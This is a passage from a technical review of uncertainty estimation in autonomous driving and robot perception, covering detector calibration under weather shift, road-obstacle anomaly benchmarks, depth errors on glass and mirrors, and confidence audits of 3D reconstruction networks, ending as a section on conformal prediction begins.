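A low calibration error can also come from boxes with scores too low to be useful. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept every box with a score above 0.001 and got about 150 boxes per image from YOLOv8x, far more than the number of objects in a typical street scene. Most such boxes have scores near zero and are almost always wrong, so their scores are very well calibrated, which can hide larger errors among the few boxes with high scores.

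Taylor and colleagues also set a detector's threshold for reporting boxes using images from clear days, so that it would miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. At night, with the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds chosen for night scenes brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. In a second dataset, with fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, thresholds chosen for each condition met the same goal with only 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

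Shift can make scores too low as well as too high. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model on daytime and night-time street scenes to estimate the probability that each box was real. In fog, about 17% of the boxes to which it gave a probability of around 9% were real. A monitor that relied on these estimates would have been too strict in fog.

They also summarise two earlier studies that show the limits of correcting the scores. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for street scenes with artificial fog. This cut its calibration error, measured with box position taken into account, from 18.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. Oksuz and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. At its chosen threshold, it missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false. With 1,000 objects,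 these rates would mean 581 misses and about 64 false boxes, so a monitor that caught every false box would catch only about 10% of the errors.

None of these camera tests used dropout or ensembles, so they don't show how much those methods would help at night.

### Segmentation in bad weather and at night

A segmenter labels every pixel, so each of its errors has a score. *Semantic Prism* (2026) describes a test of segmenters on 406 images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The segmenters were trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street scenes. For the three networks below, the predicted and true areas of each class overlapped by only 46% to 48% on average. The AUROC compares the scores of wrong pixels with those of correct ones.

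| Segmenter | Average overlap | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 46.5% | 0.106 | 0.841 |
| DDPS-B0 | 48.4% | 0.121 | 0.816 |
| Semantic Prism | 46.9% | 0.085 | 0.908 |

DDPS-B0 was the most accurate of the three but the worst at flagging its own errors. This comparison is only a rough one because the networks make different errors. A fairer test applies two scores to the same predictions. On Semantic Prism's predictions, the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.890, and a purpose-built risk score had an AUROC of 0.908.

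Uncertainty estimates thus remain useful in bad weather, at least when every pixel counts equally. *U-SEG* (2026), a large comparison of uncertainty methods for segmentation, similarly concludes that dropout and related methods give useful estimates under many conditions but not all. However, a pedestrian whom the network confidently labelled as road would barely change an average over pixels. The example images in *Semantic Prism* include confident errors that even the new score rated as low risk.

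## Unknown obstacles on the road

A segmenter can't correctly label a crate on the road because "crate" isn't one of its classes. Most segmenters tested on this problem learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes. To detect unknown obstacles, the network must also give each pixel an anomaly score that is high on anything outside its classes. The simplest anomaly score is one minus the confidence, so benchmarks for this task directly test whether confidence drops where an unknown obstacle lies.

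### Three benchmarks

LostAndFound is the oldest of the three. Its 1,203 test images show nine kinds of object in 13 street scenes in Germany, filmed with the same set-up as Cityscapes. Many are neighbouring video frames and look almost identical. The labels also count children and bicycles as unknown, although Cityscapes contains both. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) removed the images with children or bicycles, which left 1,043.

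*Fishyscapes* (2019) has two parts. "Static" consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in, and "Lost & Found" adds labels to real images from LostAndFound.

SegmentMeIfYouCan also has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 photographs from the web in which 26 types of unknown object, such as animals, rickshaws and jet skis, can appear anywhere. For RoadObstacle21, researchers placed 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany and took 327 photographs. The benchmark scores methods only on the road area of these photographs. Anyone can download the images, but the organisers keep the labels on their own server, so teams must submit their anomaly scores to get a result. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may still design methods that suit these particular images.

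### How the benchmarks count errors

A method flags every pixel whose anomaly score reaches a threshold. Recall is the share of obstacle pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle. AuPRC, also called average precision, is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds, and a perfect method scores 100%. Random scores give an AuPRC equal to the obstacles' share of the evaluated pixels, which is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

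FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%. Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. RoadObstacle21 has about 325 road pixels for every obstacle pixel, so an FPR95 of 1% on it means more than three falsely flagged pixels for each correctly flagged one.

Both measures give more weight to large objects. Suppose a dataset contains one obstacle of 10,000 pixels and nine of 50 pixels each. A method that finds only the large one detects 96% of the obstacle pixels but misses nine of the ten obstacles. This problem could arise in RoadObstacle21, where obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels.

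Chan and colleagues therefore also count missed objects. For an obstacle $k$, let $\hat K$ be all the flagged patches that touch it, and let $A$ be the pixels of any other obstacles. The overlap is

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K|}{|(k\cup\hat K)\setminus A|} .$$

Leaving out $A$ avoids penalising a patch that correctly covers two neighbouring obstacles. An obstacle counts as missed if its overlap is at or below a set limit, and the most lenient limit is 0.25. These counts also need a fixed threshold for the anomaly score. Chan and colleagues chose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall on the test labels, which an engineer would not have in advance. They also deleted very small flagged patches, which removed many false alarms.

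### Confidence scores in 2021

The table gives the 2021 results for three scores. For dropout and the ensemble, the score is the disagreement between runs or members.

| Score | RoadAnomaly21: AuPRC | FPR95 | Missed, of 262 | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | FPR95 | Missed, of 388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 28.0% | 72.0% | 204 | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 69.5% | 175 | 3.7% | 50.6% | 351 |
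| Deep ensemble | 17.7% | 91.1% | 197 | 1.1% | 77.2% | 335 |

On RoadAnomaly21, a softmax monitor that catches 95% of the unknown pixels also flags 72% of the other pixels. The ensemble was only slightly better than random scores. On RoadObstacle21, softmax was far better than chance but missed two thirds of the obstacles. At the threshold where it catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, it also flags 16.6% of the other pixels (its FPR95), and fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle.

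The table doesn't show that dropout makes results worse, because the softmax score came from a more accurate network. On Cityscapes, the softmax network's predicted and true areas overlapped by 90%, compared with 80% for the dropout network.

Softmax did worst on a separate set of small obstacles, where it missed 1,196 of 1,203 objects at the most lenient limit. But this set is meant for testing several sensors together, including LiDAR, and its camera images are deliberately difficult, with poor light and blur. Every camera method Chan and colleagues tried on it missed more than 1,000 objects.

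### Why low confidence does not mark the obstacle

Confidence tends to be low in the wrong places, such as the edges of objects. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024), in *Mask2Anomaly*, attribute the high uncertainty at edges to classifying each pixel separately. A model can also assign the interior of an unknown object to a known class with high confidence.

For example, suppose a crate covers 40 by 20 pixels. The segmenter's uncertainty is high in a band three pixels wide on either side of the crate's outline, but it labels the middle "road" with high confidence. A monitor that flags uncertain pixels then flags 324 of the crate's 800 pixels and 396 pixels of the asphalt around it. The crate and the flagged area together cover 1,196 pixels, so their overlap is 324/1,196, or 0.27. The crate barely counts as found if the required overlap is 0.25, and counts as missed if it is 0.5.

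Unusual road surfaces also lower confidence. Chan and colleagues found that cracks and leaves can cause false alarms, and that gravel or a wet road can differ enough from the training images to look like an anomaly. The softmax score had an AuPRC of 69% on dark asphalt after rain, 40% on gravel and 2% where the sun reflected off a wet road. (The obstacles differed between these scenes as well, so the surface may not explain the whole difference.)

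Most of the ensemble's false alarms were patches of fewer than 500 pixels. Its score produced about 1.5 million separate false patches in the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, and about 1,500 remained after Chan and colleagues deleted patches below that size.

### Training on outliers

One remedy is to show the network some unknown objects during training. The most successful method in the 2021 comparison, maximised entropy, retrains a Cityscapes segmenter together with photographs from COCO that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. With $K$ classes, it minimises

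$$(1-\lambda)\,\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr)_{\text{street scenes}}+\lambda\,\Bigl(-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k\Bigr)_{\text{outliers}} ,$$

averaged over pixels. The second term is smallest when all the classes get the same probability. The anomaly score is then the entropy of the probabilities. AuPRC rose to 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, and FPR95 fell to 15.0% and 0.8%. But at the most lenient limit, the method still missed 85 of 262 objects and 136 of 388.

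In their 2022 paper, Chan and colleagues explain why outlier data help in principle. Since rarity alone depends on the encoding, they propose comparing two densities, one for normal data and one for anomalies:

$$-\log\frac{p(z)}{p_{\text{anom}}(z)} .$$

Switching to an equivalent encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the result no longer depends on the encoding. The choice of examples to represent anomalies now affects the result, and a network that learns from COCO objects may still fail on other kinds of object.

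### Comparing the image with a reconstruction

Reconstruction methods can detect an obstacle even if the segmenter is confident in the wrong label. In image resynthesis, a second network draws a street scene from the segmenter's labels alone, without using its confidence. If the segmenter has labelled a mattress "road", the drawing shows road there, and a third network compares the drawing with the photograph to find the mismatch.

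In the 2021 tests, image resynthesis reached an AuPRC of 52.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and 37.2% on RoadObstacle21. A variant called road inpainting erases patches of road and fills them in from their surroundings. It missed 79 of the 388 obstacles, the fewest of any method tested, but falsely flagged 580 patches, compared with 151 for maximised entropy. Its FPR95 was 47%, meaning that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels also flagged 47% of road pixels.

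Later work has mostly moved away from reconstruction. One objection is that reconstruction tends to cause false alarms on complex or repetitive textures. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of methods for detecting road obstacles, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), for this objection.

### Rejecting what no class claims

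Newer segmenters such as Mask2Former don't classify each pixel separately. They use around 100 queries, and each query outputs a set of class probabilities and a mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe how a method called Maskomaly turns this into an anomaly score. If $c_i$ is the highest class probability of query $i$ and $m_i(x)$ is its mask value at pixel $x$, the main part of the score is

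$$s(x)=1-\max_i\, c_i\,m_i(x) ,$$

taken over the queries that are confident of a known class. The mask values at a pixel don't have to add up to 1, so every query can leave it unclaimed. Suppose the road query has a class probability of 0.98. Where its mask value is 0.99, on asphalt, the score is 0.03. On a crate where the mask value is 0.10 and no other query responds, the score is 0.90. The method fails if the road mask extends over the crate, because a mask value of 0.95 there would give a score of only 0.07.

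Yan and Elger add a search for holes in the road mask. They fill in the outline of the road, cut out each region inside it that the mask leaves uncovered, and pass it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If CLIP assigns the region to a known class, such as a car, with high confidence, the region's score drops to 0.05. Otherwise the score rises to 0.99. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised AuPRC from Maskomaly's 17% to 67%, and to 75% when CLIP's options also included descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". This step does not help detect obstacles that leave no hole in the road mask. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses CLIP's descriptions of known classes, mainly to suppress false alarms in the background.

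### Features from general-purpose vision networks

PixOOD uses no outlier data. It takes features from DINOv2, leaves that network unchanged, and divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. De Martino and colleagues describe the steps. For each class $c$, a small added network scores how well the patch fits the class. PixOOD also measures the distance from the patch's features to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of that class. It then compares this pair of numbers with the pairs for training patches of the same class. The result, $F_c$, is the share of training patches that look no more typical of the class than the new patch does. The anomaly score is

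$$s=1-\max_c F_c .$$

If a patch looks less typical of road than 98% of real road patches, $F_{\text{road}}$ is 0.02. If it fits the other classes no better, its anomaly score is 0.98. Unlike the softmax, this calculation lets a patch fit every class badly.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists recent results on SegmentMeIfYouCan's withheld labels. The table compares some of these results with two scores from 2021. RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, while MultiShiftSeg scores individual pixels.

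| Method | RoadAnomaly21: AuPRC | FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability (2021) | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximised entropy (2021) | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

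The improvement is large. At an FPR95 of 0.07%, about four in five flagged pixels on RoadObstacle21 belong to an obstacle, compared with fewer than one in fifty for softmax. Anyone who judges the field by the 2021 confidence baselines will badly underestimate it. But Mu and colleagues measure performance only per pixel, so these results don't show how many small obstacles the newer methods miss completely.

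### How far the gains carry over

Training on outliers works best when the test data resemble the training data. PEBAL, which learns from objects pasted into street scenes, has an AuPRC of 92% on Fishyscapes Static, where the unknown objects are also pasted in. Yan and Elger attribute the strong results of outlier-trained methods on that set to this similarity. On the real photographs of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, PEBAL drops to 59%, and on RoadObstacle21, the obstacle part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, to 5%. Such a large drop isn't inevitable, since maximised entropy also trains on outliers and does worse than PEBAL on both parts of Fishyscapes but far better on RoadObstacle21.

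Mu and colleagues argue that training on pasted objects leads a network to detect odd textures. The network may then miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane, because both look normal at the roadside. They therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and placed them on the road. After removing implausible images, they had more than 6,000 for training. They also trained on conventional pasted outliers, so the leaderboard results don't show how much the relocated objects contributed.

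The best method also depends on the dataset. LARAD has the highest AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21, but on Fishyscapes Lost & Found it gets 78%, against 94% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on the layout of a scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. PixOOD gets only 69% on RoadAnomaly21. Yet it gets 96% on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images that supplied about a third of RoadAnomaly21, so the type of image is unlikely to fully explain the lower score.

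SegmentMeIfYouCan provides labelled validation sets of only 10 and 30 images for checking that a method runs correctly, and Chan and colleagues warn that they don't represent the test data. On the 30 obstacle images, the softmax score has an AuPRC of 43%, nearly three times its test result. Yan and Elger report an AuPRC of 93% for their method on the same images. That figure is hard to compare with the test results in the table.

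The road-only rule also hides false alarms elsewhere in the image. De Martino and colleagues tested a smaller version of PixOOD on LostAndFound, first scoring only the road area, as usual, and then the full image. AuPRC fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, and FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels, so an AuPRC of 0.2% is barely better than chance. The road makes up only about 15% of these images, so at the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, the method must be flagging more than four fifths of the pixels off the road.

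This result probably overstates the problem somewhat. De Martino and colleagues treat LostAndFound as fully labelled, but according to Chan and colleagues the labels cover only the obstacles and the road. Flagging an unfamiliar object beside the road would therefore count as a false alarm. A vehicle could also ignore alarms outside the road, but it would have to locate the road using another perception output, which can be wrong, whereas the benchmark uses its labels. RoadAnomaly21's evaluation covers 96% of each image, and PixOOD's FPR95 of 54% there suggests the problem isn't confined to LostAndFound.

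De Martino and colleagues also tested their versions of PixOOD on railway scenes with computer-generated obstacles, again scoring the full image. The best AuPRC was 57%, with an FPR95 of 30%, on images 1,792 pixels wide. With images 640 pixels wide, the system processed 75 per second on an embedded computer, but the best AuPRC fell to 40%.

LiDAR doesn't yet solve the problem either. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) combined LiDAR with eight cameras and tested the system on recordings of real unexpected objects on roads. They measured FPR95, the share of normal points wrongly flagged when the system catches 95% of the points on unexpected objects. Adding the images reduced it from 35%, for an earlier LiDAR-only method, to 11%. That still amounts to 20.6 million false points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan, while the unexpected objects account for about 45 points per scan.

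## Wrong depth on glass, mirrors and blank surfaces

A clean glass door looks mostly like the room behind it, whereas an unknown obstacle on the road at least looks different from the asphalt around it. A depth network can therefore output the distance to the far wall of the room with no sign that anything is wrong.

### What cameras and depth sensors measure

*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a glass pane has almost no visual features of its own. A camera aimed at it mainly records the scene behind it or a reflection. A mirror shows a complete second scene. If a robot stands 2 metres from a wall mirror and a chair stands 3 metres in front of the same mirror, the chair's reflection appears about 5 metres from the robot, behind the wall.

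Stereo cameras find distance by matching points between two images. A point that shifts by $d$ pixels between cameras a distance $B$ apart, with focal length $f$ in pixels, lies at

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d} .$$

With a focal length of $f=700$ pixels and cameras $B=0.1$ metres apart, a shift of 35 pixels between the two images means a distance of 2 metres, and a shift of 14 pixels means 5 metres. The chair reflected in the mirror shifts by about 14 pixels and matches very well between the images, so the computed distance is 5 metres, although the robot would hit the mirror after 2. Comparing the images doesn't reveal the error, because the reflection in a flat mirror has the same geometry as a real chair 5 metres away.

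Patches of a blank white wall look alike, so when a stereo algorithm compares the left and right images, a shift of 14 pixels fits about as well as one of 35. The algorithm can at least detect that many matches are equally good.

Sensors that emit their own light also fail on glass. A laser pulse may pass through the pane, bounce off at an angle or return too weakly to register. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* that LiDAR detects glass reliably only from close up and nearly head-on. Depth cameras sometimes return no value for glass, and a robot can detect that the value is missing, but they often return the distance to whatever is behind the glass.

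The distance to whatever is behind the glass is sometimes the right answer. A robot about to drive through a glass door needs the distance to the pane, while a car watching a pedestrian through the side of a bus shelter needs the distance to the pedestrian. A network that outputs one distance per pixel can give only one of the two. Benchmarks for glass usually count the distance to the pane as correct. Zheng and colleagues, for example, marked points on window frames and other surfaces level with the glass, fitted a plane through them and used it as the true surface.

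### How a wrong label teaches low uncertainty

False sensor distances also get into the training data, as in the earlier example of a laser scanner pointed at a window. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OptiGeo* that these false labels often remain after the usual cleaning because they are neither missing nor obvious outliers.

The Gaussian loss from the first section compares the output only with the label. For a group of pixels that the network can't tell apart, the loss is smallest when the predicted distance is the average of the labels and the predicted variance is their variance. Suppose a pane is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 6 metres away, and the sensor records the wall in some of the training images.

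| Labels that record the wall | Output distance | Output standard deviation | Gap between output and pane, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 1 |
| 90% | 5.6 m | 1.2 m | 3 |
| 99% | 5.96 m | 0.4 m | 10 |

When the labels are split evenly between the pane and the wall behind it, the network outputs a depth in the empty space between them, with a large uncertainty. As the share of labels that record the wall grows, the uncertainty shrinks and the output moves further from the pane. If every label records the wall, the only uncertainty left to learn is the sensor's noise.

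Blank walls should cause less trouble here. A laser measures a matt wall well, so the depth labels are correct, but images that look alike have different labels because the walls are at different distances. The loss therefore trains the network to predict a large variance.

DUSt3R, a network that takes a pair of photographs and outputs a 3D point for every pixel, uses the kind of confidence-weighted loss described earlier for Depth Anything 3. So do its successors, including MASt3R and VGGT. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, write it as

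$$L=\sum_i\left(C_i e_i-\alpha\log C_i\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the distance between the predicted and the labelled point, $C_i$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. After training, $\alpha/C$ serves as an estimate of the average error of the pixels that share the confidence $C$. If 90% of the labels record the wall in the example above, the best output is the wall itself. The average distance to the labels is then 0.4 metres, and the network estimates an error of 0.4 metres while the pane is 4 metres away from its output.

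The estimate $\alpha/C$ also can never exceed $\alpha$, however poor the output is, because these networks compute the confidence as $C=1+e^x$, which is always above 1.

Deng and colleagues found direct evidence that this kind of confidence reflects agreement with the labels. StreamVGGT learned from another network's outputs instead of measured distances. Its errors were about as large as it estimated when checked against those outputs, but 2.2 times as large as it estimated when checked against measured distances.

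### Five methods on one depth network

Landgraf and colleagues added five uncertainty methods to Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network. One method trains the network with the Gaussian loss, and another uses a confidence-weighted loss like DUSt3R's. The other three measure disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout runs, between ten output stages that share one encoder (a "sub-ensemble"), or between the outputs for an image and its flipped copies.

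A pixel counted as wrong if its distance was off by a factor of 1.25 or more, and it was flagged if its uncertainty was above the median for its image. This flags half of all pixels, so a random score would catch about 50% of the errors. The table shows the share of errors caught for the largest version of the network.

| Method | Indoor rooms (NYUv2) | Streets (Cityscapes) | Household objects (HOPE) | Aerial images (UseGeo) |
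|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss | 91% | 62% | 61% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Sub-ensemble | 73% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Flipped images | 60% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| Learned confidence | 27% | 49% | 43% | 48% |

The Gaussian loss did best on three of the four datasets and took no longer to run than the plain network, while dropout took ten times as long. But the Gaussian loss had just one strong result, with a false-alarm rate of about 48%, and was only modestly better than chance on streets and household objects. Landgraf and colleagues attribute its failure on aerial images to the large distances, which inflate the loss.

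Learned confidence never beat chance in this table. This isn't conclusive evidence about DUSt3R's confidence, because Landgraf and colleagues used a different error term and trained on only 795 images for the indoor test.

The comparison has no separate results for glass or mirrors. The indoor images contain some, but their reference distances come from a depth camera, which can also be wrong on glass.

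### How large the errors are compared with the estimates

Deng and colleagues tested the confidence of seven networks of the DUSt3R family on 13 datasets, none of which focuses on glass or mirrors. Most of the networks have two output stages, so there were 168 combinations of network, dataset and stage.

They conclude that confidence ranks errors well. Within an image, the median rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, so the ranking is useful but far from dependable. In half of the combinations, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images. On those images, the network tended to be more confident where it was more wrong.

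The size of the estimates was much worse. In the median combination, it was off by a factor of 2.4, nearly always because the network underestimated its errors. The underestimate also grew with confidence:

| Network | Actual error ÷ estimated error, lowest confidence | Actual error ÷ estimated error, highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| MonST3R | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| CUT3R | 2.0 | 7.6 |
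| MASt3R | 2.1 | 15.2 |

Where MASt3R is most confident and estimates an error of 10 centimetres, the average error is about 1.5 metres. Part of this gap comes from errors in the overall size of the scene, which the audit counts against MASt3R and CUT3R but not the other networks. On one indoor dataset, these size errors explained 55% to 64% of MASt3R's overconfidence.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence stage for DUSt3R until its estimates matched the errors on the training images, but the new stage was still overconfident on new images. MonST3R's errors were 1.4 times its estimates on scenes it had trained on and 2.3 times on other scenes from the same datasets. For St4RTrack, the ratio was 1.0 on training scenes and 6.1 on the others.

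A simple correction works better. It replaces each estimated error $\hat\sigma$ with $e^{c}\hat\sigma^{b}$, where $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each network and dataset. With constants fitted on other datasets, the median combination of network and dataset was off by a factor of only 1.35, but single scenes still differed widely. The correction doesn't change how pixels within a dataset rank by estimated error, so it only helps an engineer choose a threshold.

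Other designs also estimate the size of their errors poorly. Marigold generates several depth maps for one image, and Deng and colleagues used the disagreement among ten of them to build intervals that should contain the true distance for 90% of pixels. The intervals contained it for only 17% to 41%. UniDepth V2, which predicts its error directly, overestimated its errors by a factor of 3 to 34.

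### A test on transparent and reflective objects

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, did test uncertainty on such objects. Their method, Trust3R, keeps MASt3R's trained network and adds an evidential output for each 3D point. On ordinary indoor scenes, this raised the rank correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.28 to 0.49.

They then used 32 scenes from Tricky24, a collection of images of transparent and reflective objects, and checked whether uncertainty was higher near the objects' outlines than elsewhere.

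| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MASt3R's confidence | 0.452 | 91.5% |
| Trust3R's uncertainty | 0.479 | 87.9% |
| Random score | 0.5 | 95% |

Trust3R did better than MASt3R, but both AUROCs are below chance, and a monitor using Trust3R would have to flag 88% of the rest of the image to catch nearly all of the outlines. Zhu and colleagues still describe the result as better awareness of unreliable geometry.

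However, the test doesn't measure depth errors. It counts every pixel within three pixels of an outline as a target and every other pixel as a non-target, whether or not its depth is wrong. An uncertainty score that correctly flagged a whole glass would be penalized for flagging the middle. Uncertainty also tends to rise with distance, so a far background may score higher than a nearby object. The result is therefore weak evidence about the catch rate on glass, though it gives no reason to expect a high one.

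Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their output distribution has a single peak. It can't represent a depth that is either 2 metres or 6, so it can only widen to cover both. The Gaussian loss has the same limit.

### Errors that the confidence hides

A network's internal features may contain signs of error that its confidence doesn't reflect. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, looked for such signs in VGGT, which also estimates the camera's position for each photograph but gives no confidence for those positions. On 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, its estimated positions were grossly wrong for 35%, judged by points that people had matched by hand.

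Srinivasan and Nordström left VGGT unchanged and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict these failures from VGGT's features. They tested the probe on kinds of scenes it hadn't trained on and used VGGT's confidence in its 3D points as the baseline.

| Measure | VGGT's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| AUROC, most confident half of pairs | 0.699 | 0.900 |
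| Catch rate, with about 350 pairs flagged | 68% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate, with about 350 pairs flagged | 23% | 13% |

The second row matters most for silent failures. VGGT still failed on 12% of the pairs it was most confident about, and the probe was much better than VGGT's own confidence at identifying these failures. The gap was even larger for a second network, π³, with an AUROC of 0.622 for its confidence and 0.917 for a probe.

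The warning appears only in the layers that combine the two photographs. In the earlier layers, which process each photograph separately, the probe's AUROC never exceeded 0.652. The later layers' features apparently retain evidence that the two views don't fit together.

The study's findings may not carry over to glass and mirrors. It covers camera positions, not depth, and a reflection in a flat mirror is completely consistent between the two viewpoints. A probe would need some other clue, such as the mirror's frame, and training it would require images with the true surface marked.

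### Current accuracy on transparent objects

Depth networks have become much better at transparent objects on tables. In *GHOST*, Zhao, Gu and Gao (2026) tested five recent networks, including Depth Anything 3, MoGe-2 and VGGT. Between 93% and 97% of the estimated distances were within 10% of the true distance. Repainting the transparent regions to look opaque before running the networks raised that share to 97–99%.

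Such figures can hide the error that matters to a robot. If a drinking glass is 60 centimetres from the camera and the surface behind it is at 65 centimetres, a network that ignores the glass is off by only 8% and counts as correct. The results for surface angles were worse, with the networks off by 29 to 43 degrees on average without repainting.

If a network ignores a glass partition 2 metres away and gives the depth of the wall behind it, at 6 metres, its error is 200%. Zheng and colleagues collected 917 indoor images with windows, glass doors and similar surfaces, and called 316 of them hard because the depth sensor's error averaged more than 3% over the image. The average error over the whole image was 39% for Metric3D v2 and 50% for UniDepth V2 on the hard images, compared with 17% and 20% on the others. The hard images also contain larger areas of glass, which could explain the higher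 errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that the networks learned their mistakes from sensors.

Researchers disagree about how well Depth Anything 3 handles glass. Zhao and colleagues write that it typically predicts the depth of the background instead of the glass. Zheng and colleagues found it the best of three networks at recovering the shape of glass surfaces, though it needed a depth sensor to supply the scale. When the scale was fitted to all the sensor's readings, including the false ones on glass, the error on the hard images was 32%. A fit designed to ignore the false readings reduced the error to 17%.

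Liu and colleagues corrected the training labels instead. They first trained a large network only on computer-generated scenes, where the true distance to every pane is known. For each real photograph, they scaled this network's depth map to match the sensor's, dropped the pixels where the two differed most, and scaled it again using the rest. They used the result in place of the sensor's depth map as the label for a small network, OptiGeo. They also added 7,000 rendered images, many showing glassware.

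On TransCG, a set of real transparent objects, OptiGeo estimated depth to within 10% of the true distance for 89.6% of pixels. VGGT, which has 40 times as many parameters, did so for 89.4%. Both figures were calculated after correcting each depth map's overall scale and offset using the true distances, which a robot doesn't have.

### Robots and glass

Liu and colleagues also tested OptiGeo on a four-legged robot that had to get past transparent obstacles missing from its map. The robot reached its goal without a collision or human help in 6 of 60 trials with an ordinary depth camera, and in 47 with a version of OptiGeo adapted to output distances in metres. The robot used no uncertainty estimate, so the improvement came from better distance estimates. They warn that the network may still fail on large glass doors and windows that offer few visual clues.

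GlassGuard, built by Guo and colleagues, is designed for those surfaces and doesn't rely on a depth network. A segmenter marks the glass in the camera image. The system then uses LiDAR points from the surrounding frame to propose a flat pane, and rejects the pane if its angle doesn't fit the outline in the image. It later deletes a pane if the robot detects walkable floor where the pane should be, or if the pane doesn't line up with the glass from another viewpoint.

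Guo and colleagues drove a wheeled robot for 2.1 kilometres through nine scenes with glass doors, office partitions and glass façades. Without glass detection, the robot's planner drew a path straight through glass in two of the six scenes they illustrate. When the robot used GlassGuard, the detected panes blocked those paths. The team presents these as examples and did not count collisions or completed journeys.

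They measured how much of the glass each method put on the map, using cubes one metre wide. A false cube is one marked as occupied when it is empty.

| Method | Glass mapped at some point | Glass within 2 m on the current map | False cubes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85% | 89% | 15 |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 82% | 84% | 17 |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues | 44% | 83% | 85 |
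| MonoGlass3D | 61% | 98% | 290 |

MonoGlass3D, a network that predicts panes directly from the image, maps almost all nearby glass but wrongly marks so much free space as obstacles that the robot's planned paths sometimes shorten or disappear. GlassGuard leaves far more room to drive, but at any moment its map is missing 11% to 16% of the glass within 2 metres. The segmenter probably causes some of these misses, since it found 83% of the glass pixels in one image collection and 92% in another. When it misses a pane completely, GlassGuard has nothing to check, and the map shows open space.

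## Conformal prediction and the loss of its guarantee

Unlike the uncertainty methods described so far, conformal prediction guarantees how often its estimates will be right. It takes a network that is already trained and turns each output into a set of classes or a range of distances that contains the truth with a probability the engineer chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but only if the cases encountered in use are like those in the calibration data.

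### How split conformal prediction works

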